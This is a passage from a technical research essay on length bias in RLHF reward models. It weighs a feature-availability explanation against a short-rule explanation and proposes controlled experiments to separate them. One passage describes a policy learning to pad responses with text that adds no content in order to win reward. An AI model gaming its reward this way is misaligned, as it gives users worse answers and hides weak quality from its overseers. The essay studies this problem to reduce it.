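or 0.66 for length and 1.10 for quality. The scale has dropped out, because the head makes up for it with a smaller weight on length (0.22, against 1.10 for quality). The table follows training at a learning rate of 0.01.

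| Steps | Contribution of length | Contribution of quality | Longer response scores higher | Correlation of score difference with which response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 100% | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 100% | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 58% | 0.73 |
| At convergence | 0.66 | 1.10 | 58% | 0.61 |

Length and quality favor different responses in 42% of pairs, and in those pairs the feature that contributes more to the score decides the ranking. For about the first 420 steps, length contributes more, so the longer response always scores higher. After that, quality contributes more, and the longer response scores higher less often than raters choose it. The correlation is still 0.61, even though length no longer decides the ranking when the two features disagree.

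Scale therefore explains why a linear head would rely on length early in training, but not why that reliance would last. It could last if training stops too soon or if regularization limits the weight on quality. A penalty on large weights affects length less, because length needs only a small weight. With a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights, length stays ahead permanently if λ is above about 0.18, which is far stronger than usual. The network could also be nonlinear, in which case the effect of scale need not disappear.

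### Amplification, nonlinearity and depth

Hermann and colleagues tested how a feature's scale affects nonlinear networks. Each of their artificial datasets had a "core" feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a "shortcut" feature that was at most equally predictive but amplified more. The two correlated at 0.6 within each class. They trained their standard network, which had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, on 3,200 examples for 100 passes. They then calculated its excess reliance on the shortcut, or shortcut bias, which can range from −1 to 1, from its decisions at 900 points spread evenly over the possible feature values.

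When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature produced a bias of 0.53. The best classifier for these data would give the shortcut only about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature, by the standard formula for two normal distributions.

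Linear networks were nearly unbiased, as the two-feature example suggests they would be after long training. One hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to create a bias, and the bias grew with depth. Nesting also affected which feature networks used. At equal amplification, they relied more on a feature that was easy to recover than on one that had passed through several random layers.

Hermann and colleagues also found the bias in image networks. In one test, a network classified pictures by the colors of a circle and a square. It relied too much on the circle when the circle was four times as large, even if the circle's color was less predictive than the square's. In bird photographs, removing parts of the background or making it gray increased accuracy on images whose background pointed to the wrong class.

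The photographs also provide the closest parallel to a reward head. One set of runs froze a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and trained only a new output layer for 15 passes. Changes to the background still affected how much the classifier relied on the bird, although pretraining was judged to help. A linear layer on top of a pretrained network can therefore be sensitive to availability, possibly because training was short. But the pretrained layers respond nonlinearly to the image, so changing the background may have altered more than the scale of one feature.

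None of these experiments used a language model, but most reward models are deep and nonlinear, and availability matters in that kind of architecture. It is unknown whether length's advantage in scale is anywhere near the factor of 64 in the artificial data.

### The kernel account

The neural tangent kernel offers an explanation of these results. For a very wide network, it stays nearly constant during training, and its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another. Lim and colleagues give the rate for a squared-error loss. After time t, the remaining error along pattern i is its initial value multiplied by

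e^(−ηλ_i t)

where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has an eigenvalue nine times that of another, its error has fallen to 10% when the other's is still at 77%. This is the same early advantage that length has in the two-feature example, where the squared scales are 9 and 1.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to study two-layer networks. They asked how strongly the learned function responds to a change in each feature's amplification. In a linear network, the response is the same for both features, whatever their amplifications. In a ReLU network it is not, and the sign of the difference depends on

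a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class means from zero, which rises with predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the bias always favors the more available one. If they are not, the more available feature has the advantage only when its product aμ is larger.

The condition gives a rough idea of how much amplification length would need to overtake a quality feature. If the quality feature is right 75% of the time, length would need more than 4.7 times that feature's amplification on WebGPT (where length's predictivity is 55.7%), 2.8 times on Stack and 2.0 times on RLCD. These thresholds apply the formula beyond its assumptions. The proof assumes that features vary little around their class means, which makes them almost perfectly predictive, but length varies a lot within each class and is therefore a weak predictor. The proof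 also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the first difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias better than its size.

Lim and colleagues object to the assumption of small variance and reach a different conclusion about linear networks. They assume that the examples form clusters, with a few large clusters in which the shortcut works and small ones in which it fails. If the cluster means are at right angles to one another, the trained network's output at the center of a cluster has the size

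πm² / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its center from zero, and V the average variance. The correct output has size 1. For clusters holding 45% and 5% of the data, with m = 2 and V = 1, the formula gives 0.64 and 0.17. With V = 0.01 it gives 0.99 and 0.95. When the data are noisy, then, even a fully trained linear network can mostly follow the larger clusters.

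This kind of shortcut learning depends on how lopsided the data are. In most of the datasets that Lim and colleagues used, the shortcut fits 95% of the training examples. If the longer response wins 66% of the time, the corresponding clusters might hold 33% and 17% of the data, and the outputs would be 0.57 and 0.40. The eigenvalues also depend on the cluster sizes, so a large eigenvalue can reflect predictivity as well as ease of extraction. Lim and colleagues also point out that the eigenvalue rises with m, while the final weight tends to fall as m grows, so the kernel may predict poorly what a network relies on after convergence.

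Memorization may also cause lasting reliance on length. Length and quality can't fit noisy preference labels by themselves, but a network with billions of parameters can memorize the remaining pairs. When a network can fit every training label, the logistic loss keeps decreasing as the scores grow, and training moves towards the solution with the largest margin between the classes. Large-scale features help create a large margin. Lim and colleagues show that the pull towards large margins isn't the only cause of shortcut learning, since a bias remains even under a strong penalty on output size.

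### Predicting which features a network will use

Availability can help explain which features a network uses because researchers can measure it before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this by fitting linear probes to image networks with random weights. Color was the easiest property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties predicted the label equally well. After training, color was much more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, the same order as before training. The less decodable property in a pair sometimes became harder to decode than it had been at random weights.

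In a second experiment, a five-layer network received 32 bits. Half of them contained a feature that a linear rule could extract, and the other half contained a feature that required an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network relied more on the linear feature even when that feature was right 80% of the time and the XOR feature was right 90% of the time. An XOR is hardly longer to write down than a linear rule on a few bits, so the result fits an explanation based on ease of extraction better than one based on rule length. Paren describes similar findings by Shah and colleagues in 2020. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, and their networks could rely entirely on the simplest feature, even when it was less predictive.

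Lovering and colleagues made such predictions for pretrained language models that had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the training data, a grammatical rule always matched the label, and a surface cue such as sentence length usually did too. They built 20 such datasets of 2,000 sentences and replaced between 0% and 50% of the sentences with counterexamples (ungrammatical sentences that had the cue). For each dataset, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model classified new sentences almost perfectly.

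Models needed fewer counterexamples when the rule had higher relative extractability, defined as the code length of the cue divided by that of the rule. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models used the rule even without counterexamples. Ease of extraction can therefore favor the rule as well as the surface cue.

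GPT-2 is the most relevant of these models because it uses causal attention, as most reward models do, though its correlation is the weakest of the four. Sentence length was usually among the easiest cues for it to extract. In three of the four tasks with a length cue, its code lengths were only 16 to 28 bits for sentence length, compared with 479 to 708 bits for the grammatical rules. In the fourth task, about words like "ever" that need a negation, the two code lengths were 214 and 240 bits, and sentence length was the hardest of the four cues to extract.

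Preference data contain many counterexamples, since the shorter response wins in 34% to 44% of pairs in the datasets discussed here. All four transformers in the experiments by Lovering and colleagues learned all 20 grammar rules when counterexamples made up half of the data or less. By analogy, length should not dominate a reward model that could learn a perfectly predictive rule about quality. But no such rule exists for noisy human preferences, and the features that predict them best may be hard to extract. The grammar results are therefore a weaker guide to how much a reward model will still rely on length.

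Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively if a target feature was present in the prompt and negatively if it was not. As the target became harder to extract, the policy needed more counterexamples to the competing cue, from 1% of the data for an easy target to 5% and then 50% for harder ones. These results exclude runs in which training failed to produce a good policy. Because the experiment tested how a policy learns from rewards, it suggests that ease of extraction could matter again after the reward model is finished.

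These language-model studies are correlational, and the features they compare differ in many ways besides extractability. The pattern is fairly general, though, since *MultiContrievers* cites work from 2022 in which the extractability of gender in language models predicted gender bias. The amplification experiments are causal, but they used only artificial data and images.

### The availability argument

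Applied to response length, the availability argument has four premises.

- A linear head can read length from the final-token state before reward training.
- Length has a larger scale there than other features that predict the labels.
- The labels favor longer responses, or shorter ones.
- Reward training turns an advantage in scale into lasting reliance.

If all four are true, we should expect reward models to rely on length more than its predictivity justifies.

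Length is plausibly readable, but nobody has tested this in the last layer with matched content before reward training. Measurements made after that training can mislead. For example, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that training a model not to use a cue can make the cue easier to extract.

There is even less evidence that length has a large scale. Its signal seems to be redundant in finished reward models, which suggests some amplification, but no published measurement compares its scale with those of accuracy, tone or formatting. Pretraining could also have increased the scale of more useful features. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues, with a proof and a toy example, that training a network to fill in masked words makes it less dependent on misleading vocabulary. If pretraining similarly helps causal models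 represent good answers, length competes with stronger features than it would in an untrained network.

The labels in the older datasets lean towards longer responses. Without that lean, when the longer response wins exactly half the time, 2p − 1 is zero, so the initial growth rate is zero however large the scale is. Easy access to length therefore can't by itself explain why Singhal and colleagues' RLCD model still favored longer responses after balancing.

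The last premise is well supported in small networks, but reward training differs from those experiments in important ways. Developers usually train for only a few passes, which makes reliance on length more likely to last. ODIN's training took about 520 steps, though that number isn't directly comparable to the 420 steps in the two-feature example. But the Adam optimizer weakens the effect of scale, so length in the example would start out growing about three times as fast as quality instead of six times. Of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, DeBERTa has the strongest length bias but the least readable length signal, so readability alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on length.

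More data may reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Paren trained transformers and feed-forward networks on two features that differed in predictivity and difficulty. With at least 80,000 examples, and proportionally longer training for the transformers, both kinds of network used the more predictive feature in every case. Length bias should therefore be weaker in reward models trained on large datasets, unless the more predictive features are too hard to learn.

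### The short-rule argument

The short-rule explanation shares the premise that the labels favor one length over another, and it needs three further premises.

- "Prefer the longer response" has a short description on a machine that we choose independently of the network.
- Rules that predict the labels better have much longer descriptions.
- Training favors rules with short descriptions.

The length rule is short in any ordinary programming language, but nobody knows how long a competing rule about quality would be. The earlier WebGPT calculation showed that a more accurate rule can win even if it is much longer, especially when there are many pairs.

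The strongest evidence is against the claim that training favors short rules. When Hermann and colleagues multiplied a feature by 64, the network's reliance on it changed a great deal, although the rule for using it changed by only one constant. If training favored short rules, reliance should have barely changed. One could reply that a network can use a large-scale feature with small weights, which have short descriptions, but this means measuring description length on the network itself instead of on an independent machine.

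Paren provides a different kind of counterexample. One dataset contained five weak parity features, each covering 2 to 6 bits and right 60% of the time, and one strong parity feature that was always right. When the strong feature covered 14 bits, specifying the 7 relevant ones took less than 12 bits, so a learner that minimized total description length would adopt it after a few dozen examples. The transformers failed to learn it even with an unlimited supply of fresh examples and 100,000 training steps. This shows that a network can fail to learn a short, perfectly accurate rule because gradient descent can't find it. Parity is unusually hard for gradient descent, though, so the result doesn't show that training ignores description length in ordinary cases.

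The evidence for the premise comes mostly from theory and from networks with random weights, so it may not apply to reward models, which start from pretrained weights.

Availability is therefore better supported as an account of which features networks in general learn to use. That doesn't show that it explains length bias, because the premise about scale hasn't been tested for reward models.

### Whether the labels are enough

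Both arguments rest on the assumption that reward models rely on length more than the labels justify. That may be false, because a model that can detect little besides length predicts the labels best by relying on it heavily. Suppose the quality feature in the two-feature example were right only 55% of the time. Its log-odds would be 0.20, less than length's 0.66. Even if length had no advantage in scale, the fully trained head would then score the longer response higher in every pair, although the labels favor it in only 66% of pairs.

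A rough calculation shows how much of the bias in Singhal and colleagues' models could arise this way. We take the length-balanced model's accuracy as an estimate of how well everything other than length predicts the labels. We then treat length and "everything else" as two yes-or-no features that are independent given the label, and weight each by its log-odds. This gives the correlation between score and length that the labels alone would produce.

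| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of length | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Log-odds of everything else | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Correlation expected from the labels | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Correlation measured | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT and Stack, the measured correlation is lower than expected, so there is no excess to explain by availability or a short rule. Only on RLCD is the measured correlation higher than expected. The calculation is crude, because real scores vary continuously and the balanced models had less training data. The balanced RLCD model also still tracked length, so its accuracy is a poor estimate of how well the other features predict the labels. But the figures are enough to show that a correlation of 0.7 need not reflect anything besides the labels, even when the labels favour longer responses only slightly.

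Longer answers are also often better. The extra text may contain a step, example or warning that raters have good reason to value. A reward model that can't judge those things directly can still use length as a sign that they are present. This is reasonable for ordinary responses, but it fails when a policy learns to add text without adding content, because length then no longer predicts what raters want. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce badly padded text even if the reward model gave length exactly the weight that its training data supported.

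## Experiments that would separate availability from description length

Response length alone can't separate the two explanations, because it is probably easy for a transformer to read and is certainly short to describe. The explanations make different predictions about cues that are easy to read but long to describe, or hard to read but short to describe. They also predict different effects from changing how easily a network can read length while keeping the rule "prefer the longer response" the same. Description length here means the length of a program in a language chosen independently of the network, such as Python, because otherwise the two explanations become the same.

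Four experimental designs follow from this. The first is to measure many cues in the starting model and check whether the measurements predict how much the trained model relies on each cue. Researchers have tried this with grammar classifiers and a small policy, but not with reward models. The other three are proposals with some precedents. One sets four specially chosen cues against a common rival, another makes length harder for the model to read, and the last makes an arbitrary cue easy to read.

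### Measuring reliance

All four designs need conflict pairs, in which the cue under study favors one response and a rival cue favors the other. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues built a test of this kind for RoBERTa in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). In each of 20 tasks, a grammatical feature (such as a main verb ending in "ing") and a surface feature (such as having more than a set number of words) both matched the training labels. The test sentences set the two features against each other. The model's score is a correlation, which is 1 if it always follows the grammatical feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

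*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) applied a similar test to preference training, using DPO to train Qwen3-8B on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with a cue that always marked the right answer. When the cue marked a wrong answer, that answer often received the highest score if DPO's constant β was 0.1 or lower. The cue was perfectly predictive in training and had no competing feature of known strength, so the result doesn't show how much availability matters.

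Counting how often a model follows the cue in conflict pairs is a coarse measure. If quality contributes slightly more to the score than length, the model never follows length in such a pair, however close the two contributions are. A regression over the test pairs gives more detail:

r_A − r_B = β_X x + β_R s + error

Here x is +1 if the cue favors response A and −1 if it favors B, and s is defined the same way for the rival cue. When researchers assign the labels themselves, they know how predictive both cues are. If the cues are independent given the label, the best possible ratio β_X/β_R is the ratio of their log-odds, and anything above it is excess reliance in Hermann and colleagues' sense. The ratio is safer to use than β_X alone because memorizing the training pairs inflates all of a network's scores.

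Researchers should record the ratio throughout training, because an advantage in scale appears first in how quickly a cue enters the score. They should also record training accuracy, to distinguish a network that has memorized its training data from one that has not yet fitted it. Paren trained transformers for 10,000 steps on an 18-bit parity. With 2,400 training examples, accuracy was 99% on those examples and 54% on new ones, because the network had memorized the training set. With 80,000 training examples, accuracy was 51% on those examples and 50% on new ones, because the network had not yet fitted the training set. With ten times as many steps, it learned the parity perfectly from the 80,000 examples.

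Single runs are also unreliable. Hermann and colleagues averaged over 10 runs, and *More Room for Language* (2024), which repeated the RoBERTa test with other models, used five random seeds at each of four learning rates. A test set of 1,000 conflict pairs would keep the sampling error within each run below 2 percentage points, and ten seeds per condition would show how much runs differ.

### Changing length without changing content

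A program can swap one surname for another in a response without changing anything else. Length is harder to change without also changing the content, because longer text usually contains more information. Kim and colleagues therefore made two kinds of edits. Content-fixed edits change the length by adding or removing filler and repetition. Length-fixed edits change the content, for example by removing details or substituting other information, but keep the length roughly constant.

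Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 945,000 edited versions, and a classifier screened out edits that had changed the wrong property. The researchers then checked whether changing only the length reversed a reward model's ranking. In 47% of 49,861 pairs, more than half of these length edits reversed it. Because the pairs were selected for having a longer preferred response, the 47% figure is not an estimate for preference data in general. Some shortened responses may also have lost details without the classifier detecting it, which would justify a reversal.

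Kim and colleagues next trained reward models on about 412,000 of the edited pairs. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent. The last column covers pairs in which the preferred response was much shorter, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
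| ODIN | 49.6 | 21.9 | 46.3 |
| Original, all weights retrained | 50.6 | 27.6 | 49.3 |
| Language model trained on edited pairs | 48.6 | 27.8 | 50.8 |
| Original, small adapters retrained | 49.7 | 28.8 | 24.8 |

The original model scored the longer response higher in about 75% of the Arena pairs, and full retraining reduced this to about 50%. That removes the preference for length, but random scoring would also give 50%. The RewardBench averages are also close to chance, which is 50% on the first version and about 25% on the second. The retrained model must have learned something about content, though, because a policy trained on its scores won 32.6% of comparisons with a Llama 2 chat model, up from 25.7% before that training, with responses about half as long.

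Both explanations are consistent with this result, because the edited pairs remove length's predictive value. The pairs are more useful here for testing. Content-fixed pairs show how much length matters when content stays the same, and length-fixed pairs show whether the model can judge content when length doesn't differ.

Edits have side effects, however. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when the instructions ask it to change only one property. In one example, it was asked to rewrite a film review full of typos so that the review no longer began with a vowel. The score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because the typos were corrected, but someone comparing only the two scores would attribute the 2-point gain to removing the initial vowel.

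Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a long response y, the estimated effect of length is

R(long(short(y))) − R(short(y))

where short(y) is a shortened version of y, long(short(y)) is that version lengthened again, and R is the reward. Both texts have gone through the rewriter, so both have lost their typos. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, giving an effect of zero. Reber and colleagues confirmed the method in cases with a known answer. As they added more typos to reviews beginning with a vowel, the simpler estimates became increasingly wrong, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. It also correctly found almost no effect of length on a sentiment classifier.

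The method gave much smaller effects of length for leading reward models of the time than a comparison of average scores for long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of such comparisons. That conclusion is less secure than their tests on known cases, because the method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and simply add to the reward. Typo correction fits that assumption, but changing length may not, because models tend to drop details when they shorten text and invent them when they lengthen it. Combining double rewriting with Kim and colleagues' check on content would give some protection against this problem. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

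### Predicting reliance from the starting model

The design that needs the least new machinery begins before reward training. Researchers would choose about 20 cues, such as token count, number of paragraphs, hedging, politeness and the opening word. For each cue, they would measure three things in the starting model's final-token state:

- how accurately a linear probe identifies the response with more of the cue;
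- the online code length of that comparison;
- how far the cue moves the state, relative to the state's other variation.

Researchers would then plant each cue in the same preference pairs, with the same predictivity and the same competing cue, and train a reward model for each. The availability explanation predicts that ranking the cues by measured availability will match their ranking by how much the trained models rely on them. The short-rule explanation predicts that ranking the cues by the length of their shortest known programs will match it better.

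Lovering and colleagues already found the first pattern in grammar classifiers, with sentence length among the cues, and Cruz and colleagues found it in a GPT-2 policy. Both groups varied the number of counterexamples. In preference data, ties could serve as counterexamples. A tie between a short and a long version of the same answer is evidence against relying on length, and it doesn't favor any other feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyzes how individual ties change reliance on spurious features and uses this to select ties.

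The main confound is that cues that are easy to read also tend to have short programs. If the correlation between code length and program length were 0.8 across the 20 cues, separating their effects would be about as hard as with 7 cues for which they were uncorrelated. A clear result would then need many more cues, or cues chosen to remove the correlation.

A model may also be able to learn a feature without relying on it when another feature is present. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words. Even those with little pretraining could learn grammatical features when there were no competing surface features, but they relied on surface features when they could use either. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, used the grammatical features with some regularity. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly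 teaches which features matter. More pretraining may instead have made the grammatical features faster to extract, which a test of whether the model can learn them at all would miss. Measuring code length could distinguish these explanations.

Length may not be the most available feature. *More Room for Language* reports that, on the same tasks, length was generally the hardest of the five surface features to detect. The sentences were short and the models were bidirectional, so the ranking may differ in a causal model that reads whole responses.

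Lovering and colleagues suggest testing whether making a feature easier to extract causes a model to rely on it more. Researchers could first train a language model on a task that makes the feature easier to extract, then on the task of interest. For length, one copy of a model could learn to report token counts and another to report something unrelated, such as the number of proper names. If availability matters, a reward model trained from the counting copy should rely more on length than one trained from the other copy. Under the short-rule explanation, there should be no difference, because the rule is the same. The counting task might also teach the model that length is important, so the token counts in that task should be unrelated to quality.

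### Four cues and a common rival

A much smaller experiment is possible if the cues are chosen so that availability and description length are not correlated. Token count and its parity are about equally short to describe, but parity is probably harder for the model to read. A courteous tone and an arbitrary list of names are both long to describe, but the tone is probably easy to read, while the names have to be learned one by one.

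An experiment to separate availability from description length could use prompts that each contain a small sum and responses that each state a total. Whether the total is correct is the rival cue, and it matches the label in 90% of pairs. The responses also differ in four other cues: length (about 200 or about 300 tokens), whether the token count is odd or even, tone (plain or courteous), and whether the surname at the end is on a favored list. Researchers choose the list at random, taking 500 of 1,000 surnames. In each run, one of these four cues matches the label in 80% of pairs, independently of the rival cue given the label, and the other three vary at random.

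Prompts should have an even number of tokens, including template markers, so that the model can use the parity of the final position without also having to compute the parity of the prompt length. The surnames should all have the same number of tokens. The favored list should come from a physical source of randomness, because a list from a seeded generator can be described briefly by giving the generator and its seed.

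With 5,000 training pairs, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Chosen response has the correct total | Rejected response has the correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Cue favors the chosen response | 3,600 | 400 |
| Cue favors the rejected response | 900 | 100 |

The log-odds are 1.39 for the cue and 2.20 for the rival, so the ratio β_X/β_R is 0.63 in the best possible model. The response with the correct total is preferred in 69% of the 1,300 conflict pairs. The best possible model therefore scores that response higher in every conflict pair, although the cue still affects the size of the score difference.

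These counts also show what a learner would do if it minimized total description length. With the rival alone, sending a label takes 0.469 bits instead of 1. Adding the cue reduces this to 0.364, which saves a further 0.105 bits per pair, or 524 bits over 5,000 pairs. The learner would therefore add the cue only if describing it took fewer than 524 bits. The table shows how many pairs each cue would need to save as many bits as its description takes. The figure for tone assumes that a program needs 3,000 characters to recognize it.

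| Cue | Description in bits | Pairs needed to repay it | Short-rule prediction at 5,000 pairs | Availability prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 104 | about 1,000 | Used | Used early, perhaps above 0.63 |
| Odd number of tokens | 136 | about 1,300 | Used | Used late or hardly at all |
| Courteous tone | 24,000 | about 229,000 | Ignored | Used early, perhaps above 0.63 |
| Surname on the list | 995 | about 9,500 | Ignored | Used late |

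The two explanations differ most in their predictions about parity and tone. If the reward model used tone but not parity, that would be strong evidence for availability, and the reverse would be strong evidence for a preference for short rules. This comparison depends only on the order of the cues, so real training need not match the bit counts exactly. Length and surnames serve as reference points. With 20,000 pairs, the surname list would also save more bits than it takes to describe, but the network would see more examples of each name, so both explanations predict that it would use the list more.

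Before testing a cue against total token count, researchers would check that the model can learn the cue alone. They would train it on pairs in which the cue always matches the label and token count is uninformative. If the model doesn't reach about 95% accuracy on new pairs, its later failure to use the cue could mean that it can't learn the cue. Warstadt and colleagues ran similar control tests and excluded models that failed. A model might well fail to learn the parity of the full token count. An easier cue is whether a response has an odd number of commas, with at most four commas per response. This rule has about the same description length, and Paren's transformers reliably learned even 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples.

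The main confound is tone. Courteous responses might contain "please" more often than plain ones, in which case a very short program would recognize most of the courteous ones. Researchers can check for this with a classifier that uses only word counts, and should rewrite or discard responses until it performs near chance. Even then, 24,000 bits would be only an upper bound on the description length, because somebody might find a shorter program.

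The cue's predictivity also matters. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train AI agents on tasks in which a superficial cue in the prompt often appeared when a search tool was needed. The agents learned to search because of the cue when at least 80% of the training examples containing it required a search, but the effect largely vanished at 70%. The finding may not apply to reward models, but it is a reason to start with a predictivity of 80%. Researchers should then repeat the experiment at 60%, which is closer to length's predictivity in real preference data.

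The short-rule explanation predicts that reliance on a weak rule falls as the data grow, which researchers could test by varying the number of pairs. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 only marginally improved standard methods for training robot reward models, and attributes this to growing reliance on spurious features. More data of the same kind may not help if the spurious and correct features disagree on few pairs. In the example with sums, they disagree on 26% of pairs, and researchers can hold that share constant as the dataset grows.

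### Making length harder to read

Another approach keeps the rule "prefer the longer response" and changes only how the network receives the length, so that length is harder to read. The labels and the rule's Python description stay the same, so the short-rule explanation predicts the same reliance on length, while the availability explanation predicts less. Researchers should first confirm with a probe that length has become harder to read, and should include a second cue, such as tone, to check that the change hasn't weakened all cues equally.

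Adding neutral text before the prompt can make a short and a long response end at the same position. Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens and the responses have 200 and 400. If 300 tokens of neutral text precede the prompt for the shorter response and 100 for the longer one, both sequences end at position 550. In a control group, 200 tokens of neutral text would precede both prompts, so the sequences would end at positions 450 and 650. The network can still compute the length by counting from the marker that opens the response, so this method makes length harder to read but doesn't hide it.

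The neutral text introduces a new cue, since the response with less of it is now longer and wins more often. The reward model might learn to prefer short introductions instead. Two sets of test pairs would reveal this, one combining different responses with equal amounts of neutral text and the other combining identical responses with different amounts.

Researchers could also number tokens with random increasing numbers instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that short and long responses often end at the same number. This should make a large difference in a model with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, but may do little in a model with rotary embeddings, where most of the position effect seems to come from the causal mask. If reliance on length didn't change, researchers would have to check the probe before counting the result against availability.

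Changing the pooling can make length easier or harder to read. Averaging over the response halves a linear length signal, so if researchers train only the head by plain gradient descent, length should enter the score a quarter as fast at first. Summing over tokens should make it enter much faster. Miao and colleagues compared pooling methods but didn't isolate length. Pooling also affects how easily the head can read every other cue, so a new comparison needs to include several other cues.

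Completely deleting length from the final-token state throughout training can't separate availability from description length, because the reward head would be unable to use length under either explanation. Deleting one fixed direction is also not enough, because the layers below can learn to encode length in another direction.

A more useful experiment would measure how quickly the network relearns deleted features. Researchers would delete the directions for length and for a tone that was as easy to read as length in the original state, then keep those directions deleted while the lower layers trained. If training favors short rules, length should return along new directions sooner than tone. If only availability matters, the two should return at similar rates, provided both remain equally easy to read in the layers below. Fein and colleagues cite 2025 work by Casademunt and colleagues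 that also removed directions during training, in that case to steer language models away from misaligned behavior during fine-tuning.

### Making an arbitrary cue easy to read

The opposite manipulation takes a cue with a very long description and makes it easy to read. Researchers would give every response a random bit b, either +1 or −1, and store the bits in a table. While the reward model processes a response, they would add

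αbu

to the last token's hidden state at some layer, where u is a fixed direction of unit length and α sets the scale. The bits would match the labels in 80% of pairs in which the two responses have different bits, and the correct total would again be the rival. This extends Hermann and colleagues' amplification from artificial inputs to a pretrained language model.

A program whose only input is the text has to contain the whole table, which takes one bit per response, or two bits per pair. Encoding the labels without any rule takes only one bit per pair, so using the table never shortens the total description, however much data there is. The short-rule explanation therefore predicts that the model will ignore the bit, while the availability explanation predicts that reliance on it will rise with α, at least early in training.

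If researchers add the bit just before a linear head and train only the head, the effect of scale should fade with long training, as in the earlier two-feature example. If they add it halfway through the network, it passes through nonlinear layers, where Hermann and colleagues found a lasting bias. The main confound is that a large α takes the hidden state outside its usual range and may disrupt the later layers. A control group should receive random bits of the same size, unrelated to the labels. If the group's accuracy on the totals falls, α is too large.

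A serious objection to this experiment, and to making length harder to read, is that both interventions change the rule's description length relative to the network. Once the bit is in the hidden state, "read the bit" is a short rule, and a defender of the short-rule explanation could say that this is the description that counts. Similarly, if neutral text forces the network to count from the response marker, the rule becomes longer for that network.

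The objection is right that the results can't refute an account that measures description length on the network itself, but comparing different values of α avoids most of the problem. If the program has to contain the table, the rule is very long at every α. If the program receives the bit, the rule is very short at every α above zero, apart from the few bits needed to write down a constant. In either case, the short-rule explanation predicts about the same reliance at α = 0.1 as at α = 10, and only availability predicts a clear rise.

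Researchers can apply the same test to length. They would find the length direction in the starting model's final-token state and multiply the state's component along it by 0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3 throughout training. Length would remain exactly as decodable along that direction, and the rule's description length would stay the same in Python and almost the same relative to the network. By the earlier calculation, a factor of 0.1 should make length enter the score about 100 times more slowly under plain gradient descent, with a smaller slowdown under Adam. Because the direction will carry some style as well as length, researchers should estimate it from pairs of responses that differ in length but not content. Control runs should rescale an unrelated direction of similar variance by the same factors.

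Description length would also predict a difference if the code used more bits for larger weights, but it would then depend directly on scale, which is part of what availability means.
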